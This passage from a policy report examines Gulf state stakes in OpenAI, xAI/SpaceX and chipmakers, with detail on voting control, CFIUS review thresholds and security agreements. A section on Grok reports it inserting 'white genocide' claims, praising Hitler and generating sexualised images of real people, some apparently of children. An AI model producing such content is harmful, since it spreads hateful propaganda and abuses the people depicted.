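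Investors are also in a stronger legal position. They used to hold claims on the profits of an entity that owed them very little, and now they own shares in a corporation whose directors owe them ordinary duties on everything except safety and security. If the directors dismissed Altman again for a lack of candour, investors could argue that the decision concerned management rather than safety, so the mission-only rule did not apply. The directors would probably win, because courts rarely second-guess the choice of a chief executive, but they would be fighting the case while trying to keep the company together.

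So the structure would probably withstand an investor's objection to a single delay. It might well fail if the chief executive refused the committee's order and the staff sided with him, because the foundation's last resort would then be to remove him, as in 2023. It is not publicly known whether the committee has ever stopped anything, and Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether it had halted a release, citing the confidentiality of its work.

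MGX could not do what Microsoft did, because it has no frontier laboratory for 700 researchers to join. It could do part of what Thrive did, because it has already bought shares from OpenAI's employees and could decline to do so again. It could also delay its payment in a second close or slow the talks on computing capacity, and it could do any of these things without mentioning a model.

### Does a crowd of funders dilute each one?

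The usual defence of taking state money is that a company with dozens of funders doesn't depend on any one of them. If Abu Dhabi asked for something unacceptable, OpenAI could refuse and turn to the others.

The early 2026 round supports this in the case of MGX. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank supplied 90 percent of the money, which left Abu Dhabi with a small share, and OpenAI could have replaced MGX without difficulty. But the round relied heavily on a few investors. Amazon alone accounted for two-fifths of it, and its announcement said that only $15 billion would come at first, with the remaining $35 billion to follow once certain conditions were met. Amazon and Nvidia are also suppliers, and OpenAI presented their investments together with agreements on cloud computing and chips.

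The defence fails for the autumn round, in which the Emirati group put in far more than SoftBank and Coatue while other investors were reducing their commitments. SoftBank had borrowed to pay the last $10 billion of its earlier investment, so it may have had little left to give. OpenAI had fewer funders to turn to when it most needed alternatives, as one would expect, since the same bad news reaches all of them.

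The funders also do business with one another. MGX and SoftBank were both founding backers of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture, and MGX runs an infrastructure partnership with BlackRock, Microsoft and Nvidia. Adebayo Ogunlesi, who joined OpenAI's board in January 2025, leads BlackRock's infrastructure business, which partnered with MGX to buy Aligned Data Centers. None of this is improper, and BlackRock would have no reason to help the Emirates get early access to a model, but these firms are poorly placed to act as a check on one another.

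Having many investors protects OpenAI best against a demand that only one of them makes. If Abu Dhabi wanted a private briefing on a model that can break into computer systems, Amazon and SoftBank would gain nothing from it, and OpenAI could refuse and risk offending MGX as long as the others kept funding it. Having many investors does very little against a demand they all share, such as the release of a profitable model. No investor had a board seat when the board fired Altman in 2023, but that made no difference because nearly all of them wanted him back.

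Faisal reports that OpenAI now plans a stock market listing for the first half of 2027. A listing would give it the alternative it lacked in the autumn, as one did for Anthropic. Until then, OpenAI still has to raise up to $9 billion, most likely from investors who have already paid.

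## xAI and SpaceX: Gulf money in a founder-controlled company

Anthropic relies on a trust and a group of founders to resist pressure from investors, and OpenAI relies on a foundation. SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February 2026, relies on Elon Musk, who can outvote all other shareholders combined. Investors from Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Abu Dhabi and Oman have put money into xAI or the companies that merged with it, and none of them could force Musk to do anything.

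### From Twitter to SpaceX

The earliest of this Gulf money went into Twitter, which Musk bought for $44 billion in October 2022. Bloomberg's *Musk's Twitter Investors Include Saudi Prince, Dorsey and Qatar* (2022) reported that Prince Alwaleed bin Talal of Saudi Arabia moved almost 35 million of his shares, worth about $1.9 billion, into the new private company instead of selling them. That made him the largest shareholder after Musk. A subsidiary of Qatar's sovereign fund committed another $375 million, according to The Daily Beast. The Saudi stake was only partly state money, because Alwaleed controls Kingdom Holding, the company that held the shares, and the kingdom's Public Investment Fund (PIF) owns a minority of it.

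Two mergers then turned these investors into part-owners of a frontier lab. xAI bought X, formerly Twitter, on March 28, 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI on February 2, 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) treats both as deals between companies under common control, because Musk controlled the buyer and the seller each time. Alwaleed's original $300 million investment in Twitter became SpaceX shares that Kingdom Holding valued at $4.5 billion in March 2026. Qatar's stake presumably also became SpaceX shares, if Qatar kept it.

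xAI did not exist when Alwaleed and Qatar backed the Twitter purchase. Nobody at the lab ever had to decide whether to sell them shares, as Anthropic's executives did when FTX's stake came up for sale. A lab that screens investors only when it raises money will miss the ones who arrive through a merger.

Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, invested $3 billion directly in xAI's $20 billion round days before the SpaceX merger, and its holding converted into SpaceX shares. Humain described itself as a "significant minority shareholder", but $3 billion is only 0.24 percent of the combined company's value of about $1.25 trillion at the merger. When SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, the PIF and Kuwait's sovereign fund each ordered between $1 billion and $5 billion worth, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Draws Billions in Orders From Middle East Funds* (2026). Public reports don't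 show how many shares they received.

### What SpaceX disclosed, and who votes

SpaceX named no state-linked shareholder in the ownership table of its prospectus, which covers directors, senior executives and anyone with more than 5 percent of a class of voting shares. Semafor's *Gulf's SpaceX investors could be set for windfall following IPO* (2026) explains that the Gulf stakes were too small to report. But 5 percent of the ordinary Class A shares was worth about $47 billion at the offer price of $135, so a government could have owned tens of billions of dollars of SpaceX without appearing in the table. Most of what outsiders know comes from the investors. Kingdom Holding has published figures that imply a stake of about a third of one percent, and Arab News' *Kingdom Holding says SpaceX stake could be worth nearly $6bn after IPO* adds that Alwaleed personally owns another 0.29 percent.

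The voting rules, by contrast, are public and clear. Class A shares carry one vote each and Class B shares carry ten. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, Musk would hold 82.4 percent of the votes after the offering, or 82.3 percent if the underwriters bought all their extra shares, which they did. Class B holders alone elect five of the eight directors. Only a majority of Class B can remove Musk as chairman or chief executive, and he holds 91.6 percent of Class B, so he can't be removed from either job unless he votes for it.

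An investor with 1 percent of SpaceX in Class A shares has about 0.2 percent of the votes, compared with roughly 0.75 percent for a similar stake in Anthropic. Humain has about 0.05 percent of SpaceX's votes.

Shareholders who cannot win a vote can sometimes propose a resolution or sue the directors on the company's behalf. At SpaceX, either step requires 3 percent of the shares, worth about $53 billion at the offer price. Anthropic's threshold for a suit over its public purpose is $2 million. Judging by the ownership table, the investment firm Valor Equity Partners is the only holder besides Musk that meets SpaceX's threshold alone. Valor seems unlikely to sue, since its founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board and the firm leases computing equipment to xAI under three contracts worth about $20 billion.

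These arrangements leave Abu Dhabi and an American teachers' pension fund equally powerless. The Council of Institutional Investors, whose members include American pension funds, wrote to SpaceX about them three days before trading began. In its letter, the council reminded the company that the council had favoured one vote per share since 1985 (CII 2026).

Musk still needs money, so further investment could in principle give a Gulf state some influence. SpaceX had $29.1 billion of debt at the end of March. Fortune (2026) calculated that more than three-quarters of the expected proceeds of the offering were already earmarked, leaving less than $18 billion for new AI infrastructure. But SpaceX can now sell shares to anyone, and Anthropic pays it $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Humain's whole investment equals about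 ten weeks of those payments.

### What the Twitter investors could see

In November 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that large investors in the Twitter purchase had signed confidential agreements on their roles and access to information. Those who had put in $250 million or more got priority, according to the Press Herald's version. Alwaleed's company, the Qatari fund and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance all put in more than that. GigaLaw's *Musk's Twitter Takeover Allows Large Foreign Investors to Access Finances* (2022) describes the access as covering Twitter's finances "and potentially its users".

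Senator Chris Murphy asked for a national-security review of the Saudi stake, and Treasury officials looked into whether they had the authority to investigate. The government never announced a review, though it normally keeps such reviews confidential.

The senator had a specific reason to worry, because in August 2022 a federal jury in San Francisco had convicted Ahmad Abouammo, who had managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East, of acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. He had taken money and a luxury watch from an adviser to the Saudi crown prince and passed on information about users who criticised the Saudi government. Prosecutors also charged an engineer, Ali Alzabarah, with looking up thousands of accounts, but he had already left for Saudi Arabia and never stood trial.

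The conviction and the investors' contracts often appear in the same sentence, but the evidence for them is very different.

| Claim | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A Twitter employee secretly worked for Saudi Arabia | Proven | Jury verdict, August 2022 |
| An engineer looked up thousands of accounts for the kingdom | Alleged | Criminal charges, no trial |
| Saudi and Qatari investors backed the 2022 purchase | Established | Securities filings |
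| Investors of $250 million or more had priority access to information | Reported | Anonymous sources; contracts unpublished |
| Their access included data about users | Possible | The same report, which says "potentially" |
| A foreign investor used its rights to obtain users' data | Unsupported | No public evidence |

Abouammo committed his crimes in 2014 and 2015, when Alwaleed already owned Twitter shares, but the prosecutors' case did not involve Alwaleed or his stake. Saudi Arabia got its information by paying an employee. Similarly, a lab's ban on technical briefings for state investors would be worth having but would not stop a state from recruiting someone with access to the models.

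SpaceX's history shows a less formal way for investors to learn about a company. ProPublica obtained a list of investors who bought into SpaceX through Tomales Bay Capital, an American firm whose founder was close to the company's executives. Funds affiliated with Bracket Capital, a firm with money from the Qatari royal family, invested about $48 million between 2017 and 2020. In 2021 the founder of Tomales Bay promised a potential Chinese investor quarterly business updates, visits to SpaceX and a chance to interview its finance chief, according to minutes in court records. The firm's lawyer says it gave investors no sensitive information beyond the funds' own finances, and nothing public contradicts this. But the investors' names became public only because a Delaware business dispute produced the list and ProPublica went to court to unseal it. A judge also had to order X to publish its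 list of almost 100 shareholders in 2024, as Quartz (2024) reported.

### Humain as host and customer

In November 2025 Humain and xAI also agreed to develop more than 500 megawatts of data centres in Saudi Arabia and to deploy xAI's Grok models in the kingdom, according to Converge Digest. This is the combination of Gulf money and Gulf data centres that Dario Amodei wanted Anthropic to avoid.

A year later, Humain's announced projects were much smaller than that agreement. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Humain announced 84 megawatts of new computing with Nvidia, including 50 for an unnamed American customer. In November a state infrastructure fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) says the chip loan covers about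 25 megawatts, while a larger loan pays for grid connections for up to a gigawatt. Even if all 109 megawatts were for xAI, they would be about a fifth of what the two companies agreed. The site would also need American export licences for its chips.

Humain is short of money for its plan to build 3 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2030. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) reports that the company is seeking billions in outside capital and may struggle to find customers. The state oil company Aramco completed its purchase of 49 percent of Humain in November and is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash this year (Abdel Azim, 2026, *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*), less than Humain spent on its stake in xAI.

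For now, Humain probably needs xAI more than xAI needs Humain. A well-known customer helps Humain sell the rest of its capacity, while SpaceX has enough computing power in the United States to rent some to a competitor. This balance could reverse if xAI came to depend on a 500-megawatt site in Saudi Arabia.

### Grok's record

Independence from investors does not seem to be enough to make a lab safe. xAI is among the labs most independent of their investors, but in July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and whose early research Musk funded, gave it a D for safety. The institute gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI a C.

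xAI published a draft safety policy in February 2025. The draft applied only to future models, and xAI promised a revised version within three months but took six. In the meantime it released Grok 4 without the safety report that its main rivals usually publish with a major model. The final policy, from August, set numerical limits. One of them concerned a test of whether a model will contradict what it believes when a user pressures it to lie, and xAI's limit was a rate below one in two. A model that lied 49 percent of the time would have passed.

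Grok had several public failures over the same period. In May 2025 it inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised change to its standing instructions. In July it posted praise of Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed an update that had been live for 16 hours. The company launched Grok 4 the day after the posts.

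The most harmful episode began in late December 2025, when users found that Grok would edit photographs of real people to undress them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. A person with knowledge of xAI told CNN that Musk had long been unhappy about what he saw as over-censoring in Grok. SpaceX has since told investors that its AI products and X have faced claims and investigations over deepfakes and other matters.

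xAI announced its $20 billion round, with MGX among the investors, on January 6, 2026, while users were still making these images. Humain's $3 billion went into the same round. The Gulf funds may have complained in private, but there is no sign of it, and they had no votes with which to insist. There is also no sign that they caused any of these failures. xAI made its own decisions and many of them were bad.

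Governments had more effect than shareholders. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January, and regulators in Britain and California opened investigations. X then restricted the feature, first to paying subscribers and later by barring edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Brazil's supreme court had gone further in 2024, freezing the local assets of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, over alleged violations by X. SpaceX did not own X at the time, but the two were connected through Musk.

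SpaceX plans two board committees, one for audit and one for pay and nominations, and neither is responsible for safety. No one at the company can halt a release over the chief executive's objection, as OpenAI's safety committee can. If Musk decided to withhold a dangerous model, his votes would protect that decision better than any trust could. He has taken AI risk seriously before. In March 2023, the month he became xAI's chief executive, he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

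But a state that wants something from xAI needs to persuade only Musk. He also runs Tesla, has interests in several other companies, and periodically visits senior royals in the Gulf, as Semafor notes. A government could offer him a favour for one business in return for a decision at another, and outsiders would be unlikely to find out.

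## Cerebras and GlobalFoundries: what US security reviews ask of Gulf-owned chip companies

Humain and MGX hold small stakes in SpaceX, and outsiders cannot see what information those stakes entitle them to. The American government can find out through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of departments chaired by the Treasury secretary. CFIUS has already reviewed Abu Dhabi's investments in the chip industry. G42's plan to buy more of Cerebras, which designs AI chips, delayed the company's stock-market listing. Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund Mubadala owns most of GlobalFoundries, which the Pentagon still trusts to make chips for American weapons.

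### How small a stake CFIUS can review

CFIUS can review a deal that could give a foreigner control of any American business, whatever it makes. Control does not require a majority stake. The regulations, which CustomsMobile reproduces, define it as the power to decide important matters, "whether or not exercised", and a special share or a contract can confer it. In their examples, a foreign company with 9 percent of the shares has control because it can veto the dismissal of senior executives, and a holder of 7 percent has control because it can terminate significant contracts. A holder of 13 percent does not have control if it has one director out of seven and only ordinary protections, such as the right to buy enough new shares to avoid dilution.

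Since 2020 CFIUS has also had authority over smaller stakes in sensitive businesses, meaning those that deal in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or Americans' sensitive personal data. The size of the stake doesn't matter. According to FindLaw's *Covered investment*, it is enough for the investor to get any one of these:

- access to important technical information that is not public
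- a seat on the board, a right to nominate a director or a right to observe meetings
- involvement, other than by voting shares, in substantive decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data

SpaceX is clearly a sensitive business because it makes rockets, which the United States controls as defence articles. Whether Anthropic and OpenAI are sensitive businesses depends partly on whether export rules control their models, since the regulations define critical technologies mostly by reference to those rules. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models suggests that some models may qualify, depending on the order's legal basis. The table assumes that a lab's models qualify and shows what CFIUS could do about a Gulf fund that owns 1 percent of the lab.

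| What the fund gets with its shares | Can CFIUS review the stake? |
|---|---|
| Annual accounts | No |
| Notice that a new model is finished, without technical details | No |
| Training methods or other know-how needed to build the model | Yes |
| A board observer | Yes |
| A right to be consulted before the lab releases a model | Yes |
| A veto over the dismissal of the chief executive | Yes, because it amounts to control |

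The consultation right is the most relevant to safety decisions. Under the regulations, a deal can be reviewed if it gives a foreign investor a part in certain decisions, including the "release" of critical technologies. The drafters were thinking about technology leaving the country, but the wording would also cover a contract that let MGX argue for the commercial release of a withheld model. It would not obviously cover informal pressure, such as a telephone call from MGX's chair.

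The rule on information also has a gap. According to FindLaw, the information has to be necessary to design, develop, test or produce the critical technology. Financial results don't count, and neither does a bare notice that the company has completed a prototype. A briefing on which computer systems a withheld model can break into would probably fall outside the definition too, because nobody needs that list to build the model. Yet the list might be the most sensitive document held by a lab trying to restrict knowledge of a dangerous capability.

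The rules are better at covering rights granted after the original investment. If a lab sold a fund shares on purely financial terms and gave it an observer seat two years later, granting the seat would itself be a new transaction that CFIUS could review. The committee also considers whether several foreign shareholders answer to the same state, so it could look at MGX, Mubadala and G42 together if all three owned part of one company.

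Investors are harder to identify when they invest through someone else's fund. CFIUS used to accept summary information about them if they were passive and the fund manager was in control. Since 2023, the committee may require details about every investor in the fund (Covington, 2023). Qatari-linked money went into SpaceX through such funds before the change.

### When a state-backed buyer must file

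Most filings are voluntary. Companies make them because CFIUS rarely reopens a deal it has cleared, but it can review an unreported deal years later and ask the president to unwind it. A full review takes up to 90 days before the deal goes to the president, who alone can block it and has another 15 days to decide.

According to eCFR's *Substantial interest*, a government-backed buyer must file for US security review if it is acquiring at least 25 percent of the votes in a sensitive business and a single foreign state holds at least 49 percent of the buyer. The filing is due 30 days before the deal closes. No state investor in a frontier lab is close to 25 percent of the votes. At Anthropic, a fund would need about half of the Class A stock to get a quarter of the general vote, and at SpaceX, no one else can reach 25 percent while Musk holds 82 percent of the votes.

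The 49 percent test can also miss state money that passes through several companies. In the regulations' example, a government owns 75 percent of a company that owns 49 percent of the buyer. The government's interest in the buyer is then 36.75 percent, so the rule does not apply. If the middle company owned 51 percent, it would count as the buyer's parent and the government's interest would be 75 percent. For an investment fund, the test depends on who owns the manager, not whose money the manager invests, so attracting pension funds to MGX's $50 billion fund wouldn't change its position under this rule.

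A separate filing rule is much more likely to affect a lab's shareholders. According to eCFR's *Mandatory declarations*, an investor must file, however small its stake, if it gets one of the listed rights, such as an observer seat, in a company whose critical technology would need an American licence for export to the investor's country. An Emirati fund would have to file if it took 0.1 percent of SpaceX with an observer seat, but not if it took 3 percent with no special rights. Investors from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand can qualify for an exemption, but those from the Gulf and Singapore cannot.

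These thresholds give both sides a reason to keep a stake passive. Lawyers for American start-ups routinely write contracts that deny a foreign investor technical information, observer seats and a say in technology decisions, so that the deal stays outside CFIUS's jurisdiction. The "narrowly scoped" financial stakes that Amodei described in his 2025 memo would also stay outside it, whether or not he had CFIUS in mind.

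### Conditions, monitors and fines

When CFIUS finds a risk it can reduce without blocking the deal, it negotiates a mitigation agreement, a set of binding conditions on the company and its investor. Typical conditions keep certain data in the United States, limit who can see source code, and require a government-approved security officer or director. The departments that signed the agreement monitor compliance. They read the company's regular reports, visit its sites, and often require the company to pay for an outside monitor who reports to the government.

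A company that breaks an agreement can be fined up to $5 million per violation, the value of the transaction or, under rules from late 2024, the value of the investor's stake, whichever is greatest. CFIUS can reopen a deal if the breach is intentional and serious. In 2024 it disclosed a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile US, which is majority-owned by Germany's Deutsche Telekom, for failing to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and failing to report some of the incidents promptly.

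The Trump administration wants fewer open-ended conditions. Its *America First Investment Policy*, a February 2025 memorandum, says mitigation agreements should generally consist of concrete steps that a company can finish by a set date. A year later, the Treasury asked the public for ideas on mitigation, monitoring and enforcement, according to *The Known Investor Program for CFIUS ‘Frequent Fliers’* (2026). Steps with an end date work well for moving a database, but a ban on technical briefings is useful only if it lasts as long as the investor holds the shares.

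### Cerebras and its largest customer

G42 bought about 1 percent of Cerebras in 2021 for $40 million and also had an option to buy more shares at a discount, according to EnterpriseAM's *G42 cleared to buy non-voting shares in chipmaker Cerebras*. It was far more important as a customer, providing 83 percent of Cerebras's revenue in 2023 and 87 percent in the first half of 2024, according to the *Risk Factors* in the company's September 2024 filing for a stock listing.

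G42 had also agreed to buy another 22.9 million shares for $335 million by April 2025, which would have raised its stake above 5 percent, GovCon Wire noted. Reuters reported that American officials worried Middle Eastern companies could give China access to advanced AI technology. G42 in particular had been close to the Chinese company Huawei until it cut those ties so that Microsoft could invest.

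Cerebras and G42 voluntarily notified CFIUS of the purchase. NBC Miami reports that they then changed the deal to give G42 only non-voting shares and argued that CFIUS had no authority over those. In September 2024 they asked to withdraw the notice.

Their argument was incomplete, because votes are not among the three rights that bring a small stake under review. CustomsMobile's *Transactions that are not covered investments* says that a stake falls outside this part of CFIUS's authority if it comes with none of those rights. Giving up votes makes it harder to argue that an investor has control, but CFIUS can still review a holder of non-voting shares who sees chip designs, and it may not be able to review a voting holder who has no such access. So CFIUS still had reason to ask what G42 would learn and decide. G42 was also a customer, which complicated the question, since a company that buys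 most of a chipmaker's output can learn a lot about the product without owning a share.

Cerebras postponed its listing in October 2024, and CFIUS was still considering the withdrawal request the following March, according to CP24's *Cerebras IPO further delayed as US national security review drags on* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025) reported that Cerebras announced on March 31, 2025, that it had resolved "all open issues" with CFIUS. Neither side published terms, so it is unclear whether CFIUS accepted that it had no authority or approved the purchase, with or without conditions.

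Cerebras and G42 had also planned that, if CFIUS or the president blocked the purchase, they would try to agree on payments that gave G42 the same financial result as owning the shares. A lab could sign a similar contract with a state fund. The fund would not be listed as a shareholder but would still gain if the lab released a profitable model.

G42 did not keep the new shares. Cerebras withdrew its IPO filing in October 2025, days after raising $1.1 billion privately, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Computing, Chip Startup Cerebras Withdraws IPO Registration* (2025). By December G42 was no longer on the list of investors, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025), and Reuters could not learn why. In its final prospectus of May 2026, Cerebras reported that it had no non-voting shares outstanding at the end of 2025. It also reported a $363 million accounting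 gain that year on a "forward contract liability", probably its promise to sell G42 shares at what had become a very low price.

G42 gave up a large gain by exiting. It would have paid $14.66 a share for 22.9 million shares, which would have been worth $4.2 billion at Cerebras's IPO price of $185. The stock then rose almost 70 percent on its first day, according to Fortune's *Cerebras soars almost 70% by market close in a true blockbuster IPO* (2026). Nobody has shown that CFIUS forced G42 out. Cerebras may have wanted to go public without another argument about Abu Dhabi, which would still be an effect of the review.

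Cerebras's dependence on customers in Abu Dhabi hardly changed. G42's share of revenue fell from 85 percent in 2024 to 24 percent in 2025, but the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, an Abu Dhabi institution that the prospectus treats as a related party of G42, accounted for another 62 percent. Together they supplied 86 percent. Either would have had as much commercial leverage over Cerebras in 2025 as G42 had before the review.

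Abu Dhabi also kept an indirect link to Cerebras through Alpha Wave, an investment firm that held 6.5 percent of the company before the listing. About two-thirds of that holding, or 4 percent of the company, belongs to a fund whose general partner is a joint venture between Alpha Wave and Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment manager. Lunate's majority owner, Chimera, is part of the business empire of MGX's chair, Sheikh Tahnoon, according to press reports. The fund's shares carry 20 votes each, unlike the non-voting shares G42 agreed to take. There is no sign that the fund has misused its position or that CFIUS objected to it.

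OpenAI has since become Cerebras's dominant customer, agreeing to buy more than $20 billion of computing capacity. It also lent Cerebras $1 billion and received warrants to buy up to 33.4 million non-voting shares for almost nothing if it buys enough capacity. The contract bars Cerebras from selling certain products to named competitors, so OpenAI has influence over whom Cerebras may supply without having any voting rights. CFIUS would not normally examine such a contract, because OpenAI is American.

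### GlobalFoundries and the agreements for foreign-owned contractors

Abu Dhabi's stake in GlobalFoundries is much larger. ATIC, a state company, set up GlobalFoundries in 2009 with the factories of the American chipmaker AMD. The ATIC name reappeared in 2024 on the vehicle that bought FTX's Anthropic shares. GFS Research's *Mubadala* (2026) reports that Mubadala owned 81 percent of GlobalFoundries at the end of 2025, while GFS Research's *Mubadala control structure* gives about 77 percent, based on a different shareholder filing. Mubadala sold $1.8 billion of its shares in May 2026, according to *Mubadala Technology Investment Company in Sale of GlobalFoundries Shares* (2026) by its lawyers, Cleary Gottlieb.

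The Pentagon accepted this ownership partly because it had little choice. It had relied on IBM's factories in New York and Vermont for its most sensitive chips, and in 2015 IBM paid GlobalFoundries to take over those factories. CFIUS cleared the deal. In 2023 the Pentagon gave GlobalFoundries a new ten-year contract for secure chips, worth up to $3.1 billion.

A company with foreign owners can do classified work for the United States only after it has addressed what officials call foreign ownership, control or influence. The Defense Department chooses the arrangement for doing this based on how much power the foreign owner has.

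| Instrument | Typical case | Who runs the company |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The foreign holder cannot appoint a director | The existing board, which formally shuts the holder out of classified work |
| Security control agreement | The holder can appoint a director but does not control the company | The existing board, with at least one outside director whom the government has approved |
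| Special security agreement | The foreign owner controls the company | Approved outside directors, who must outnumber the owner's representatives |
| Proxy agreement or voting trust | The foreign owner controls the company | Approved American citizens, who vote the owner's shares and sit as directors |

Under a special security agreement, the owner keeps representation on the board, but the company needs an extra government finding before it can access the most sensitive categories of classified information. A proxy agreement removes that requirement because the owner gives up control over nearly everything except a few large decisions, such as selling the company, merging it or declaring bankruptcy. Under both agreements, a permanent board committee supervises security. The company must control and record visits and electronic communication between itself and the owner, and report to the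 government every year.

Mubadala's majority stake is too large for a board resolution or a security control agreement. A proxy agreement cannot cover GlobalFoundries as a whole, because directors with links to Mubadala sit on the parent company's board. The remaining options are a special security agreement or a proxy board over the American subsidiary that does the classified work. The commercial business, which is most of the company, can stay under its owner's normal control.

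These safeguards seem to have protected secrets well enough for the Pentagon to keep buying, but they did not ensure that the company kept developing leading-edge chips. In August 2018, GlobalFoundries, then wholly owned by Mubadala, stopped developing its most advanced generation of chips because it could no longer justify the cost. Mubadala had invested billions of dollars over nine years and wanted the business to support itself. The Pentagon lost the prospect of a trusted American source of leading-edge chips. No security agreement required Mubadala to keep investing, and it could decide to stop without access to classified information.

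A lab that came to rely on one state for its capital would be exposed in the same way, though MGX and the other funds are nowhere near that position today. The company may also have been right to cancel the chips, since they would probably have lost money.

### Faster reviews for known investors

Since 2025, American policy has aimed to attract more investment from allied governments. The *America First Investment Policy* called for a fast track for investors from allied and partner countries, provided they avoid partnerships with America's adversaries. Pillsbury notes that the policy named sovereign wealth funds and advanced technology.

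The result is the Known Investor Program, under which CFIUS collects information on frequent investors before they file anything. The Treasury published its proposal on February 9, 2026, according to Sidley's *U.S. Treasury Publishes Its Proposal for a “Fast Track” CFIUS Known Investor* (2026). Cleary Gottlieb's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) explains that the proposed criteria concern an investor's record with CFIUS and its ties to adversary countries and sanctioned parties, and don't formally limit the program to particular countries. Hughes Hubbard's *CFIUS Seeks Public Input on Proposed Known Investor Program* adds that the relevant ties include staff and supply chains as well as ownership.

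The US fast-track program for foreign investment was still a pilot in September 2026. A Treasury official told The National that it should go live early in 2027 and described the advance checks as "super deep due diligence" (*US expects to roll out fast-track foreign investment programme next year*, 2026).

Some of the labs' shareholders would meet the criteria more easily than others. Mubadala has dealt with CFIUS for many years. MGX was founded only in 2024, and its co-founder G42 would have to show that it had fully cut ties with its Chinese partners. A fund that takes only passive stakes may never have filed with CFIUS, so the investors that seek the least influence over a company could find it hardest to qualify.

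*Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS*, from the think tank CSIS, warns that even investment between allies can give adversaries access. It cites a German drug company's bid for another German company, which CFIUS flagged because the buyer belonged to a Chinese investment firm. The program's advance checks should help CFIUS identify hidden owners of this kind. But a fund that passes them could still ask a lab for an observer seat or a technical briefing, and CFIUS would have to examine those terms deal by deal.

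CFIUS has not announced a review of any sovereign stake in Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI. This is only weak evidence that no review took place, because the law requires CFIUS to keep filings confidential and companies usually disclose them only when a listing or a delay makes it necessary. If the stakes carry no special rights, CFIUS may have had nothing to review.

### Britain and the European Union

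Britain's National Security and Investment Act, in force since 2022, covers British as well as foreign buyers. In 17 sensitive sectors, including parts of AI, a buyer must get approval before its holding passes 25 percent of the shares or votes, and a deal made without approval is void. The government can also review a smaller stake if it gives the buyer "material influence" over the company's policy. That test could cover informal influence that the American list of rights misses, but it would not cover a small shareholder that receives technical briefings and has no influence.

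In the European Union, national governments decide whether to allow foreign investments, and the European Commission gives opinions. The EU's 2019 regulation lets them consider whether a foreign government controls or heavily funds the investor. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed on a revision that requires every member state to screen investments in areas including AI. The Commission can also examine whether foreign subsidies distort a takeover, a power the United States lacks. In November 2025 it approved the purchase of the German chemicals company Covestro by Abu Dhabi's state oil company ADNOC, after ADNOC agreed to give up an unlimited state guarantee. This kind of review addresses the advantage state money gives a buyer over its competitors, and would matter to a lab only if a fund tried to buy it outright.

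### What a lab could borrow

CFIUS's national security concerns sometimes overlap with safety independence. If MGX pressed a lab to release a model that can break into computer systems, the committee would have good reason to object. But it would have no obvious reason to object if a Gulf fund pressed a lab to release a companion chatbot that the lab thought was harmful to teenagers.

The rules for defence contractors could work against a lab that wants to delay. They exist partly to stop a foreign owner from interfering with classified contracts, so interrupted supply counts as a harm. If a lab's directors needed the Pentagon's approval, the lab would be well protected from Abu Dhabi but would find it hard to refuse the Pentagon. Mitigation agreements carry a milder version of this risk, because the government that monitors the company may also want to buy from it.

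Some of the instruments would still be useful if a lab adopted them by contract and had its own trustees or safety committee enforce them. A proxy board is a weaker candidate because it deals with an owner's votes, and a fund with 1 percent of a lab has hardly any.

An information barrier would be more useful, provided it went beyond the CFIUS definition to cover test results and descriptions of dangerous capabilities as well as the know-how for building a model. A lab could also copy the rule on changed rights. Any new right for a state investor, such as an observer seat or a private briefing, would then go to the trustees or the safety committee before taking effect, even if the investor bought no more shares. An outside monitor could check both and report to the same people, although the lab would pay the monitor, as companies under CFIUS agreements do.

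The contact records that foreign-owned contractors keep may suit AI labs best, because the hardest form of influence to observe is the hope of future funding. A lab could log every request from a state investor about models, customers or sites, and show the log to directors who have no part in raising money. If MGX's chair called the chief executive about a delayed model during a funding round, those directors would know about the call when they next discussed the delay. The investor would also have a reason to hold back requests, since it could no longer assume they were private. But the log would miss cases in which executives released a model early without being asked, because they expected a delay to displease MGX.

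## Chips for the Gulf: export licences tied to investment

CFIUS reviews what Gulf states buy in the United States, while the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which American chips they can import. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the best AI chips, so a country that wants to run large models domestically usually needs the bureau's permission. Abu Dhabi and Riyadh have the land, energy and money for data centres but can't make the chips, and American labs need capital. The states seeking export licences are therefore often the same ones that own shares in the labs.

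The United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) treat chips and investment as parts of one bargain. The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department authorised chip sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its pledges. When the department loosened its export controls in July 2026, it justified the change partly by Emirati investment in American industries, including AI. MGX's shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX presumably count towards that investment, so a stake in a lab may earn Abu Dhabi goodwill in Washington as well as a financial return.

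### Microsoft's terms for G42

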